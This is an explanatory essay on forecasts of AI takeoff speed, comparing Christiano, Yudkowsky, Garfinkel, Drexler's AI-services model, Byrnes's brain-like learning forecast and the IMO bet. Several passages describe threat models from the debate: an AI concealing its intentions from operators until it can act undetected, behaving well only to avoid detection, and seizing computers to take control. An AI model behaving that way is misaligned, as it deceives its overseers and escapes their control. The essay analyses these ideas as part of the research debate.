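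These cases show that Christiano's second premise is sometimes false, but not that it will be false for AI. Christiano had already accepted the nuclear example, and said he would be largely persuaded if the arguments about AI were anywhere near as strong as the arguments for expecting a jump from nuclear weapons. Physicists could explain in advance why a bomb would have a threshold, but nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. Alexander pictured someone who has walked a thousand miles across a gently sloping plateau and met three cliffs. That person would still need a particular reason to expect the biggest cliff yet to be just out of sight.

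Yudkowsky's argument about timing was stronger. Christiano argued that an AI mediocre at improving itself must come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky accepted the order but asked how long the interval would be. People took about 10,000 years to go from mediocre improvement of their own thinking to building crude AI systems, which is an instant on the scale of evolution. The corresponding interval in AI might be a month, or even an hour. Christiano's claim that weaker systems come first does not rule this out, so he also needs to claim that AI will still be improving at roughly its ordinary pace when it takes over the work of improving AI.

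Alexander found that further claim plausible. He saw AI research as the joint product of human and AI labour, with the human share falling as AI improves. Before AI can do without human help, it will need only a few seconds of it for each breakthrough, so removing the last person should make little difference. He thought Yudkowsky would be wrong to reply that only a fully general AI can do serious research. Interns probably do much of the work in some laboratories, even though they need a brilliant professor for certain problems, so an AI with two thirds of a researcher's ability would also be useful.

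The two men also disagreed about whether a gradual rise in ability would be visible. Yudkowsky argued that laws and slow institutions prevent useful inventions from changing much. In his example, people can design a vaccine in a day and then wait years for permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour hardly helps, while an AI that kills everyone doesn't need permission. Christiano replied that there was plenty of room for improvement in factories, solar panels, robots, chips and mining equipment, and that it was unlikely that every country would refuse to build them. But he conceded that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people were at first unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to the AI's ability, and then one day began to.

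An AI might also hide its own progress. Yudkowsky argued that a system able to conceal 95 per cent of its intentions would do nothing suspicious, because its operators might catch it, but could act once it was certain of concealing everything. Its behaviour would then change abruptly even if its skill at concealment had grown smoothly. This is a sound objection to the view that gradual growth in ability will give gradual warning, but it assumes that the AI has objectives of its own and reasons about its operators.

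Alexander illustrated a simpler version of the problem with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts near zero and triples every year. People can measure its IQ only vaguely. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal. When it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, although the rate of progress has been the same throughout.

### Crowded fields and hidden paths

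AlphaGo was the hardest case for Christiano to explain. Yudkowsky said that it contained little new technology compared with earlier AI, yet broke the trend in Go performance. Christiano answered that individual programmers had written the best earlier Go programs, and that a large laboratory could easily pull ahead of them. He thought the jump was still worth only a few years of ordinary progress. He expected the field to be very different for developers of general AI, because companies would already have spent trillions of dollars on research and made the easy improvements. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if AI research spending instead leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year.

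Yudkowsky doubted that money would be spread so evenly. An industry can be crowded while hardly anyone works on the idea that turns out to matter. The world was spending heavily on travel when the Wright brothers built an aeroplane, and on weapons when physicists built the first reactor. Companies were investing billions in better software when about fifteen people at DeepMind built AlphaGo. Yudkowsky borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's word "secrets" for valuable truths that few people know, and said that Christiano's forecast required that there be no such secrets on the path to general AI.

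That is a fair description of what Christiano needs, and Yudkowsky admitted that the condition might be met. He could imagine dangerous AI first coming from further work on technology that had already made people rich, or even on technology that many people were rushing to profit from at the time. Since then, companies have put most of their AI spending into large trained models. If such models lead to general AI, the decisive steps will come where competition is strongest, as Christiano expected. Yudkowsky's objection still applies if general AI requires a different kind of system that few people are building.

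The exchange also covered several more specific arguments for a jump.

| Reason to expect a jump | Christiano's answer | Yudkowsky's reply |
|---|---|---|
| General AI will be a side effect of other work. | People will see it coming and invest heavily. | A project will build it on purpose, and its prototype will be far ahead of anything on sale. |
| One missing ingredient makes AI general. | Few technologies have depended on such an ingredient. | Humans, the Wright Flyer and transformers are examples. |
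| Ability soars once a system can learn anything. | AI will pass this point while still too weak to transform the world. | That is plausible, but a hundred times more computing power could soon make the system dangerous. |
| Understanding arrives all at once. | There is no clear reason why it should. | Skills for simple tasks can turn out to work on very different ones, as they did in humans. |
| People will put powerful AI to use much faster than weak AI. | Systems in between will take an intermediate time. | Most delay comes from law and bureaucracy, which an AI that takes over can ignore. |

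Yudkowsky's reply about computing power is the most relevant to scaled training. Christiano may be right that AI becomes general while it is still weak, but developers who see an exciting result can then spend far more on the same method, and nothing in his answer guarantees that several years will pass before they do. But developers can only increase their spending sharply if they have been holding back, because a company that already spends nearly all it can raise cannot suddenly spend a hundred times more.

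Forecasts gave little support to either Christiano's or Yudkowsky's view. Christiano guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers adopted it everywhere. Christiano complained that a view which allowed both outcomes could not take credit for predicting either. This was a fair criticism, but Yudkowsky did commit himself on investment, saying that trillions of dollars flowing into AI, with revenues to match, sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

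Some months later, Yudkowsky and Christiano found a question on which their forecasts differed. Yudkowsky thought it somewhat more likely than Christiano did that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Alexander advised readers to move a little towards Yudkowsky's view if it happened. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal score. This is evidence that Christiano had underestimated the pace of AI progress in mathematics. It is much weaker evidence on whether AI will rise suddenly, because fast progress can still be smooth.

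### Garfinkel: a brain in a box

Garfinkel examined the assumptions behind the classic arguments. The usual one is a scenario he calls the "brain in a box", in which the world has only minor, narrow AI tools until a laboratory produces a system that can do whatever a human brain can. Nobody has lived or worked with anything like it. The system has no rivals of similar ability, and its builders have had no weaker version to learn from.

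Garfinkel contrasted this with a "smooth expansion", the gradual growth in tasks, generality and independence he had described in his 2020 interview with Lempel and colleagues. In that case, a newly general system would have capable rivals, some of which would outperform it in their own specialities. People would also have had years to notice faults in weaker systems, and companies that wanted to sell those systems would have had reason to fix the faults.

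Yudkowsky doubted that people would learn the right lesson. In the exchange with Christiano, he imagined an early AI that understands a little of its situation and avoids actions that its operators would detect and dislike. He predicted that the operators would congratulate themselves on how well it behaved. If he is right, smooth expansion gives people practice at fixing the faults they can see while AIs get better at hiding faults. That makes smooth expansion less reassuring, but gives no reason to expect a brain in a box instead.

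*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) distinguishes two hypotheses that people often treat as one. "Sudden emergence" means that general AI, which matches people across the board, appears abruptly, without a long series of nearly general systems before it. "Explosive aftermath" means that once general AI exists, its abilities increase very quickly.

Sudden emergence of general AI and explosive progress afterwards can each occur without the other. AI might broaden gradually over twenty years until one system could do every human job, after which millions of copies took over AI research and achieved decades of progress in months. Or a laboratory might find a missing idea and reach human ability almost overnight, but then find every further improvement much harder, so that no explosion followed.

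Advanced AI could therefore emerge gradually and still improve explosively afterwards. The long record of smooth progress shows how AI improves when people do most of the research, but the explosive aftermath would begin once they no longer need to. After a gradual emergence, many organisations would have strong systems when the explosion began, so it would be harder for one project to capture all the gains. People would also have had longer to prepare, which is partly why Garfinkel doubted that the explosive aftermath should get all the attention.

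Garfinkel's distinction also helps explain why the 2021 exchange made so little progress. Most of Christiano's evidence concerned the years before AI overtakes people. Yudkowsky said that his more confident claims were about what happens after AI has left the human range, and he allowed that systems less general than humans might "hang around for a few years" first. He could therefore concede much of the case for sudden emergence and keep most of his conclusion. Christiano's argument also covers what happens afterward, because he expected AI to be speeding up research well before it could do without people. He needs that claim to be right to rule out an explosion confined to one project.

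### Gradual growth can be fast and dangerous

The word "slow" has caused confusion. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called a takeoff "fast" if it lasted months, weeks or days and "slow" if it lasted years or decades. Christiano called his forecast slow, but he expected the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI to last years, not decades. According to Alexander, he also put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

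A steady acceleration can become extremely fast towards the end. In the chat, Christiano mentioned doubling times for AI progress that shrink from 12 months to 6 and then to 3. If the pattern continued, five doublings would take about 23 months and multiply ability by 32. In theory, all later doublings would fit into the following three and a half weeks. Limits on factories, experiments and electricity supplies would presumably interrupt the series, but progress could still become too fast for people to respond to, even without a sudden jump.

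Alexander returned to this in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), an essay on the researcher Tom Davidson's model of AI growth. Early systems such as Codex speed up research a little, and later ones do most of the research, so the last stages take much less time than the first. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* adds that AI may be too small a part of the economy to affect total output until just before it transforms everything. Economic growth, which Christiano used as his test, could then change suddenly even though the technology had improved steadily.

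Christiano argued that a slow takeoff means AI changes the world sooner, because weaker systems have large effects before the strongest ones exist. Yudkowsky thought this wording misleading because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to arrive later. They therefore expect AI's effects to start growing only a little earlier than he does, and to peak later. Both claims can be true, since Christiano measured time back from the arrival of superintelligence and Yudkowsky measured it forward from the present.

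Christiano was still concerned about the risks. When Filan (2021) interviewed him about how advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, he was working at the Alignment Research Center on aligning future machine learning systems with human interests. Gradual growth would give governments and researchers warning and a chance to test systems slightly below human ability, but the outcome would depend on competition among companies and states that nobody could control. A sudden rise would give less warning, but the one organisation in control could act without waiting for others.

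Alexander ended his account with the view of Raemon, a LessWrong writer who thought Christiano's future might be the more frightening one. Raemon argued that people could not plan for a single decisive moment, because partly transformative systems would keep changing the situation before it came. Some of those systems might cause a catastrophe without being especially clever. People who learned to manage them might still be unprepared for later systems that improved themselves and pursued their own objectives.

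## The case for AI services, and what general-purpose models did to it

Hanson, Christiano and Garfinkel mostly argued about how quickly AI would rise and how many organisations would share in it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, asked whether very capable AI had to be a single system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed that general intelligence could belong to a growing collection of services, each limited to its own task, with no need for an all-purpose agent. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services (CAIS). He wrote the text between late 2016 and late 2018, and it came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3.

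### General ability without a general system

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. Effective Altruism's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), the transcript of an earlier talk, adds that each task has limited time and resources. Drexler's main example was translation. The system receives a text, returns a translation and stops. It may need to know a lot about history, psychology and chemistry to translate well, but it doesn't need plans for the world outside the text.

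Drexler equated general intelligence with the ability to develop new abilities. His collection of AI services can do this because some of the services build others. They identify what a customer wants, design a service, train and test it, and monitor how it performs in use. The collection can therefore grow towards covering every task even if each service stays narrow. AI could also speed up AI research this way without any system modifying itself.

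Drexler sketched how such a collection might find the right service for a job. Neural networks already turn images and sentences into lists of numbers, with similar items getting similar lists. A network could do the same for tasks and services. The system would then compute a new task's list and look for the services with the closest lists. If one matches well, it does the job. If the closest service is only a near match, it can be fine-tuned for the task. If nothing is near, the task goes to a service that takes more time and resources to design and train a new one. Drexler pictured the services as tiles that gradually cover a space of possible tasks. The search was already practical, since existing software could find the 100 nearest lists among more than ten million in milliseconds.

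Drexler expected AI to develop like this mainly because specialisation has advantages. An organic chemist and a financial manager can train separately because their subjects have little to do with each other, and a company gains nothing by merging their daily work. He thought the same would hold for machines. He cited a 2017 translation system in which a managing network sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts specialised in different features of language without anyone assigning them, and the design allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity.

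Many large language models now use that design. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. The division of labour that Drexler noticed has spread, but mostly inside single networks, whose experts are not useful on their own.

Machines can also separate learning from acting. An AI doesn't need to improve itself as it works, although that is natural to imagine because people learn on the job. A maker of self-driving cars can collect millions of miles of experience a day from its whole fleet, train a new version centrally, test it and then send every car the same fixed software. This is better than having each car modify itself, because the version on the road is the one the engineers tested.

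Drexler also thought bounded tasks would be safer. Defenders of the early picture argue that almost any objective gives an agent a reason to keep running and acquire resources. He replied that this is true of open-ended objectives, but that a task with a deadline and a budget ends. If developers train a translator to be accurate and use little computation, the training penalizes any computation it uses for something else. Customers could also get competing designs from independent systems and use other systems to look for faults in them.

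He concluded that general agents offered "no compelling value", since services could supply anything a buyer would want from one. He meant this partly as a description of AI at the time and partly as advice to keep developing it that way. He didn't think services would be safe in themselves, because they could help people build dangerous agents. He expected someone to build such agents unless others actively prevented it.

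### One model for every task

The case for AI services was weakest on generality. "Generality is a challenge, not a default", Drexler wrote, and he found it hard to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. He also thought it would be surprising if one network design were best for choosing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. This was a reasonable view when most AI systems did one job each. Within a few years, though, researchers were using transformers for both translation and image recognition. By 2023 one model, GPT-4, could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

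AI researcher Matthew Barnett made the resulting objection in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023). He had understood Drexler to mean, perhaps wrongly, that companies would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, and that automation would spread slowly from the tasks that were cheapest to automate to the most expensive. Barnett thought this would be extremely wasteful once adequate performance required something like 10²⁵ FLOP of training, and that it would make more sense to train one general-purpose model and adapt it to each task at little extra cost.

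In Barnett's example, automating a task from scratch costs $1 trillion, so automating 100 tasks costs $100 trillion. If $999 billion of the cost of each task pays for general ability that every task can share, and only $1 billion pays for adapting it, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all 100 together cost about $1.1 trillion. If companies spend $1 trillion a year, automating each task from scratch takes a century, at one task a year. With shared general ability, they automate the first task at the end of the first year and finish the other 99 about five weeks later. Barnett called this one big "lump" of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted.

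The lump depends on how much of the cost the tasks can share. The table holds Barnett's price for the first task constant and varies the shared part of the cost.

| Shared part of the first $1 trillion | Cost of each further task | Cost of 100 tasks | Time at $1 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 trillion | $100 trillion | 100 years |
| 50 per cent | $500 billion | $50.5 trillion | 50.5 years |
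| 90 per cent | $100 billion | $10.9 trillion | 10.9 years |
| 99.9 per cent | $1 billion | $1.1 trillion | 1.1 years |

Even when tasks share 90 per cent of the cost, automation is spread over a decade. For the early language models, the shared part was very large. Ouyang and colleagues reported that training GPT-3 to follow instructions took less than 2 per cent as much computing power as pretraining it. But developers have since spent far more on reinforcement learning after pretraining. Barnett's examples also included stacking boxes and driving cars, and adapting a model to these tasks takes robots, sensors and safety tests as well as computing power. Pretraining on text probably helps less with them than with programming.

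Barnett also pointed out that generality comes in degrees, since GPT-3 was more general than GPT-2, and GPT-4 more general still. He guessed that training compute would have to grow by only five to ten orders of magnitude to take AI from automating a few valuable tasks to automating almost everything people do. At the yearly growth that Sevilla and Roldán estimated, five orders of magnitude would take seven or eight years and ten would take about fifteen, though better methods would shorten both times. Barnett thought the low end of his range would mean a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, but one that looked little like Yudkowsky's foom.

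A commenter on Barnett's post was harsher on Drexler. The commenter thought that GPT-4 was more unified than Drexler's writing had suggested, and that a forecast Yudkowsky posted on Facebook in 2017 looked more prophetic. Yudkowsky had imagined a research AI made of neural networks that act on a picture of the world built by other networks, with preferences that nobody could really read. He had also imagined that parts of the AI would modify themselves, which GPT-4 does not do.

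### What Drexler conceded

Drexler reviewed the report in 2023. He thought its abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but now accepted that a single general technology could provide many of them. In 2019 he had also argued that a general agent would be needlessly complicated, because its builders would have to pack every ability into one system. He judged that language models undercut this argument significantly but not decisively, because they suggested how one system could hold so many abilities. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them.

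He defended most of the rest. Developers still adapt general models to particular jobs through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and instructions, so general ability makes specialisation easier. Pretraining also strengthened his distinction between learning and acting, because a model learns from text without acting in the world. He expected the leading general products to combine several models, even for language tasks.

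This defence changes what a service is. A program trained only to translate can do nothing else, but a general model told to translate can still write software or draft a fraudulent email, and a different instruction may be enough to make it do so. Much of the safety that Drexler wanted must now come from the instructions, permissions and budgets around the model. He had always allowed a translator to have broad knowledge, but he relied on training for efficiency to keep its computation on the task, whereas developers of general models train for breadth.

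Around the start of 2026, Drexler restated his case in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which condenses 27 earlier articles. He describes intelligence as a resource and compares a large AI project to a human institution. In such a project, several models propose competing plans and others criticise them. People choose a plan with advice from AI systems, specialised systems with fixed authority and resources carry out its parts, and monitoring systems report problems so that people can revise the plan. No component needs to pursue the project as its own goal, and the structure should work even if some components are unreliable.

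Drexler also says that compound systems, which combine several models or other components, have become dominant. His evidence is a February 2024 post in which Berkeley AI researchers made the weaker claim that leading results increasingly came from such systems. The post was almost two years old when he cited it. A compound system can also use the same general model in several roles, so the spread of these systems doesn't show that specialised models are taking over.

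*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, lists questions on which he says little, including when people would want agents even if other powerful AI systems were available. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected to Drexler's statement that optimisation means minimising the use of resources, since a salesman, for example, optimises by selling as many goods as possible. Drexler was writing about tasks with a fixed goal, where the method that uses the fewest resources is often the best. But his safety argument depends on tasks having fixed goals, and customers will also want AI for open-ended goals such as raising sales.

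### Contests between general and specialised systems

Barnett's argument is about cost, and it doesn't show that a general system is better at any particular job. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a rare direct comparison. It involved o1 and its successor o3, two general models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, the researchers built o1-ioi, a version of o1 with further training on programming problems and a hand-built selection procedure. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem and ran them on test inputs that the model had also generated. It grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, scored the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest parts. With o3,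 the researchers gave the model the whole problem instead of dividing it into parts. It wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and they submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write.

Under contest rules, the specialised system o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, near the middle of the human field. Choosing its submissions at random would have scored 156 on average, so the hand-built selection procedure added nearly 60 points. The general model o3 scored 395.64, well above the gold-medal mark of about 360. o1-ioi passed that mark, with 362.14 points, only when it could make 10,000 submissions per problem instead of the permitted 50.

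The researchers also tested the models on past contests from CodeForces, a competitive programming website.

| System | Rating | Percentile among human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without training in long reasoning | 808 | 11 |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi, with extra programming training only | 1,807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, also discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 | 96 |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2,214 | 98 |
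| o3, with no hand-built procedure | 2,724 | 99.8 |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points. The next general model, o3, scored 510 points higher than the specialised o1. Through training, o3 had also learned part of what the engineers had built by hand. On some problems, it first wrote a slow, simple program and used it to check the answers of a faster one.

The comparison was not controlled. OpenAI had trained o3 with more computing power, and the version that attempted the olympiad problems had newer training data. Although the researchers scored that version after the contest, the problems were too recent to be in its training data. A fair test of the hand-built procedure would need to try it on o3 as well. The result shows that a better general model overtook a specialised version of an older one, but not that specialisation no longer helps.

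Specialisation was back by 2026. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a model and an answer-refining procedure that researchers built specifically for the 2026 informatics olympiad. They chose the adaptations based on results on the 2025 problems. Like o1-ioi, the system is a language model with further training. There may be a cycle in which engineers add special methods to a general model, the next general model learns some of them, and engineers then add new ones.

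General models also caught up in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours in all. The systems solved four of the six problems and were one point short of gold. A year later, a version of the company's general model Gemini solved five within the time limit, working in ordinary language, and so did an experimental model from OpenAI. But DeepMind had given Gemini a collection of worked solutions and some hints on olympiad problems, and a specialised formal-proof system from the company Harmonic also solved five, so general models did not clearly beat specialised ones in 2025.

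Specialised networks have remained most competitive where the data are not text. AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's chain of amino acids, compares it with related chains and predicts the positions of the atoms. GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the next six hours. It repeats this forty times to produce a ten-day forecast. GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90 per cent of the measures that its developers tested. That forecast came from a physical simulation, so the result does not compare specialised AI with general AI. But a network designed for huge grids of numbers probably has an advantage over a language model on such data. A general model can run such a network as a tool, which is close to what Drexler had in mind.

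### Small models as cheaper copies

Small specialised models are also cheaper to run. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so one that uses 10 billion parameters needs roughly a hundredth of the computation of one that uses a trillion. Suppose the large model costs $10 per million tokens, the small one costs $0.10, and making the small one costs $100,000. The small model then pays for itself after about 10 billion tokens. A company that sorts millions of customer messages a day will soon process that many, but making a model to answer a lawyer's one unusual question would cost far more than it saved.

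Barnett expected specialisation to survive for this reason. He thought a fairly small model might translate well enough, whereas an AI doing a chief executive's job might need as much general ability as possible. In an early example, *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Hsieh and colleagues had a large model answer training questions and explain its answers, then trained a small model on the answers and explanations. On one language test, their model with 770 million parameters outperformed PaLM, a general Google model with 540 billion, which was given only a few examples of the task.

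Some companies are now focusing on small models. Noeri, a start-up, says that in its own research a small model directing other models and tools outperformed the leading large models. Noeri also wants its models to keep learning after release, which would end the separation between learning and acting that Drexler valued.

Unlike the services of 2019, the small models now returning usually come from adapting or copying a general model, so many apparently separate services may descend from the same few parents. Barnett noted that a fault in a parent model could carry over to its descendants throughout the economy. Drexler's plan to have independent systems check one another would work less well if they had all inherited the same fault.

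## Whether today's models count as evidence

Barnett and Drexler both used language models to judge forecasts that predate those models. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of advanced AI at the Astera Institute, thinks language models are the wrong kind of AI for this purpose. In two 2025 essays, he predicted that someone will discover a simpler and far more powerful way for machines to learn, leading to a sudden, local rise much like Yudkowsky's foom. If he is right, the steady progress of language models is weak evidence of how superintelligence will arrive.

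### A learning method that nobody has found

Byrnes sets a demanding standard for general AI. It should be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. Groups of people can do this, so some way of learning must make it possible. He doubts that language models will ever manage it, however much data, training or extra software they get. In 2025 he stated this belief without arguing for it, although much of his forecast depends on it.

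Byrnes's evidence that a better method exists is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning method, which starts from random connections. The instructions for this method must be fairly short, because people have only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but no simulation based on them does anything impressive, so he infers that the main idea is still missing.

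Yudkowsky had argued for a common core of ability from similar facts. Byrnes also guesses that a brain-like AI could reach human level with about a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the brain-like AI would need about 2 × 10²², or about a fifteenth of what GPT-3 used. He thinks one consumer gaming card might be enough to train and run it, though he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips. Ten chips running at full speed, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would finish the training in about 23 days.

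Byrnes expects the step from the first impressive results to superintelligence to take at most two years and about 30 person-years of research. Language models learn by imitating human writing, which gives them useful skills early but, he thinks, leaves them near the level of what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, which he compares to how DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Most of the work on AlphaZero went into reaching the level of a skilled human, and going far beyond that took little more. Byrnes argues that because language models can already do so much, hardly anyone will notice the new method until it does something they can't, and by then its builders will have nearly everything they need for superintelligence.

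In terms of Bostrom's ratio, Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once researchers have the right method, so he expects a sudden rise even if nobody puts in more effort. His argument doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, because he thinks an AI good enough at research to improve itself would already be good enough at everything else to be far ahead of people.

Byrnes's view fits less easily with the claim that advanced systems will be few. If training is so cheap, tens of thousands of groups could afford it. One system would take control only if it acted before the others caught up. He thinks it probably could, because an AI that took over some computers could use them to take over more.

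### Why the rise might be slower

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, answered with a version of Christiano's argument that weaker systems come first. He said an early brain-like method would be inefficient. He expects someone to use a huge cluster of chips to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the immature method with language models, so its first gains might look like a continuation of existing progress. He added that a simple idea can take a long time to develop. Thirty pages would be enough to explain the core of a modern language model, but getting from early language models to today's took years.

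Greenblatt also disputed the lesson drawn from AlphaZero. He estimated that a program like it needs 30 to 300 times as much computing power to get from skilled human play to far beyond the best human player. Before AlphaZero, chess and Go programs had spent many years within the human range.

Byrnes accepted that weaker versions would exist, but thought they would be worse than language models and would look like an obscure research topic. He also doubted that imitation would help them. He argued that someone who hears a sentence she doesn't understand will ask what it means, and that a habit of repeating it would get in the way of learning. Greenblatt replied that people learn a great deal from what others say and do, and that a machine could learn from far more of it than any person hears in a lifetime.

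Byrnes then asked what would hold the new method back. A gradual rise requires some ingredient that takes years to improve, and he couldn't see which. Greenblatt suggested efficiency. If the first working version needs a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime, closing that gap will take a lot of research. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute language models need for the same performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a thousandfold saving takes almost seven years. Byrnes has since argued that those savings come from features of language models, especially their dependence on data and computing power, that a brain-like system wouldn't share. He may be right, but nobody has yet built a brain-like system on which to test this.

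Another critic argued that evolution keeps changes that are useful straight away, so the brain's method should consist of many parts, each of some use without the later ones. If there are 20 parts, researchers who have found half of them should already have a moderately capable machine. This doesn't quite follow, because researchers may find the parts in a different order than evolution did. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

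The claim that a gaming card would be enough is the least secure part of the forecast. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each needs one byte, the total is 100 terabytes, roughly the memory of 3,000 high-end gaming cards. Byrnes would answer that a machine needn't copy every connection to do the same computation, and nobody knows how many it could leave out. If the method needed a few thousand chips instead, a sudden rise would still be possible and would still surprise everyone, but fewer groups could afford the hardware.

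Language models might also reach superintelligence first, or discover the new method themselves. Byrnes expects them to help with research as search engines and programming libraries do, but not to become researchers themselves. He adds that even if they did find the method, the dangerous period he wants to prepare for would begin afterwards.

### What 2026 did to the prediction

In early 2026, Byrnes and the podcast host Liron discussed the past six months in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*. Liron, a software engineer, said that AI coding agents now did in half an hour what would have taken him a weekend. Byrnes conceded that language models had probably become more powerful than he would have guessed beforehand, if forced to guess. He also withdrew his earlier prediction that they would "plateau", explaining that chess programs haven't plateaued either, because they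 are still getting better at chess. He had meant that in some respects language models will never match a human brain.

Byrnes now expects AI models to fail at work that is truly new, where there are no books, websites or specially commissioned data to learn from. Liron replied that this hardly limits them if they can already program almost anything. Results later in the year also made it harder to say where the limit lies. By September 2026, AI models had solved every problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems. However, a computer can check the answers, which makes mathematics unusually easy to train on. Success at running a company for years can't be checked as quickly or reliably, so Byrnes's original test is still fair.

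Byrnes has since put more weight on continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills while working. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. The model can use new information in its input, but in a 2026 post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argues that no amount of input will take it to ideas far outside what it learned in training. Developers could write a program that keeps collecting data and retraining the model, but he says the continual learning would then come from that program, not from anything the model learned by imitation. He doubts that such a program would work well enough, though he doesn't try to prove this in the post.

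Other researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a major obstacle that would take more than a few years to overcome. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more hopeful. Companies release new models every few months, each trained on more recent data, so they can get some of the benefit without solving the problem.

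The year's results therefore weaken Byrnes's claim about the limits of language models, but they hardly test his forecast of a sudden rise. He gave the new method about 5 to 25 years to appear, so both he and his critics expected that it would not exist by 2026. Better language models could make the rise look more sudden, because a new method would have to improve for longer before anyone paid attention. But the method's first owner would also face rivals with much stronger AI.

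### How to score a forecast

To compare two views fairly, one can ask how probable each made an event before it happened. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and it tells a reader how far to move:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the event on view A / probability of the event on view B)

If both views made the event equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The absence of a brain-like AI in 2026 is therefore very weak evidence for or against Byrnes's forecast.

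The clearest worked example is a disagreement from November 2021, recorded in Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave an AI an 8 per cent chance of winning gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 per cent chance that the necessary ability would exist by the end of 2025. He dropped the official challenge's requirement that the AI be open-source before the contest, because it had nothing to do with ability. Christiano later treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16 per cent.

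Shortly before the 2025 International Math Olympiad, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI had yet reached a gold-medal score. An OpenAI model then reached one. It worked under the contestants' rules, without the internet or other tools, according to an announcement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025). A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and a commenter on Christiano's post reported that he had confirmed the result.

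The likelihood ratio is 16/8, or 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour. How much this changes a reader's view depends on what the reader thought before.

| Odds before, Yudkowsky to Christiano | After AI won gold | If AI had not won gold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4.4 |
| 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1.1 |
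| 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 |

Christiano had therefore accepted a test in which he would lose much more by being wrong than gain by being right. Someone who began with even odds between the two views should now put about a 67 per cent probability on Yudkowsky's. Without the gold medal, the same person would have put 52 per cent on Christiano's.

It is less clear what counts as Yudkowsky's "view" here. One commenter thought that doubling the odds on Yudkowsky's view was far too much, since neither he nor Christiano had spent long on the question, and suggested a shift of about 5 per cent. Christiano agreed that readers could reasonably move very little. The bet compared a few hours of thought about mathematics contests, but readers mostly want to know whose picture of AI is right.

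Christiano had said in advance that if he lost, he would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, meaning a very sudden one, from 30 to 50 per cent, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. He reasoned that a gold medal would suggest progress depended more on how much effort people put into a problem than on smooth gains from scaling. But he also listed questions on which the bet would provide little evidence. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and few people had invested in proving theorems by computer, so the result couldn't test his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields.

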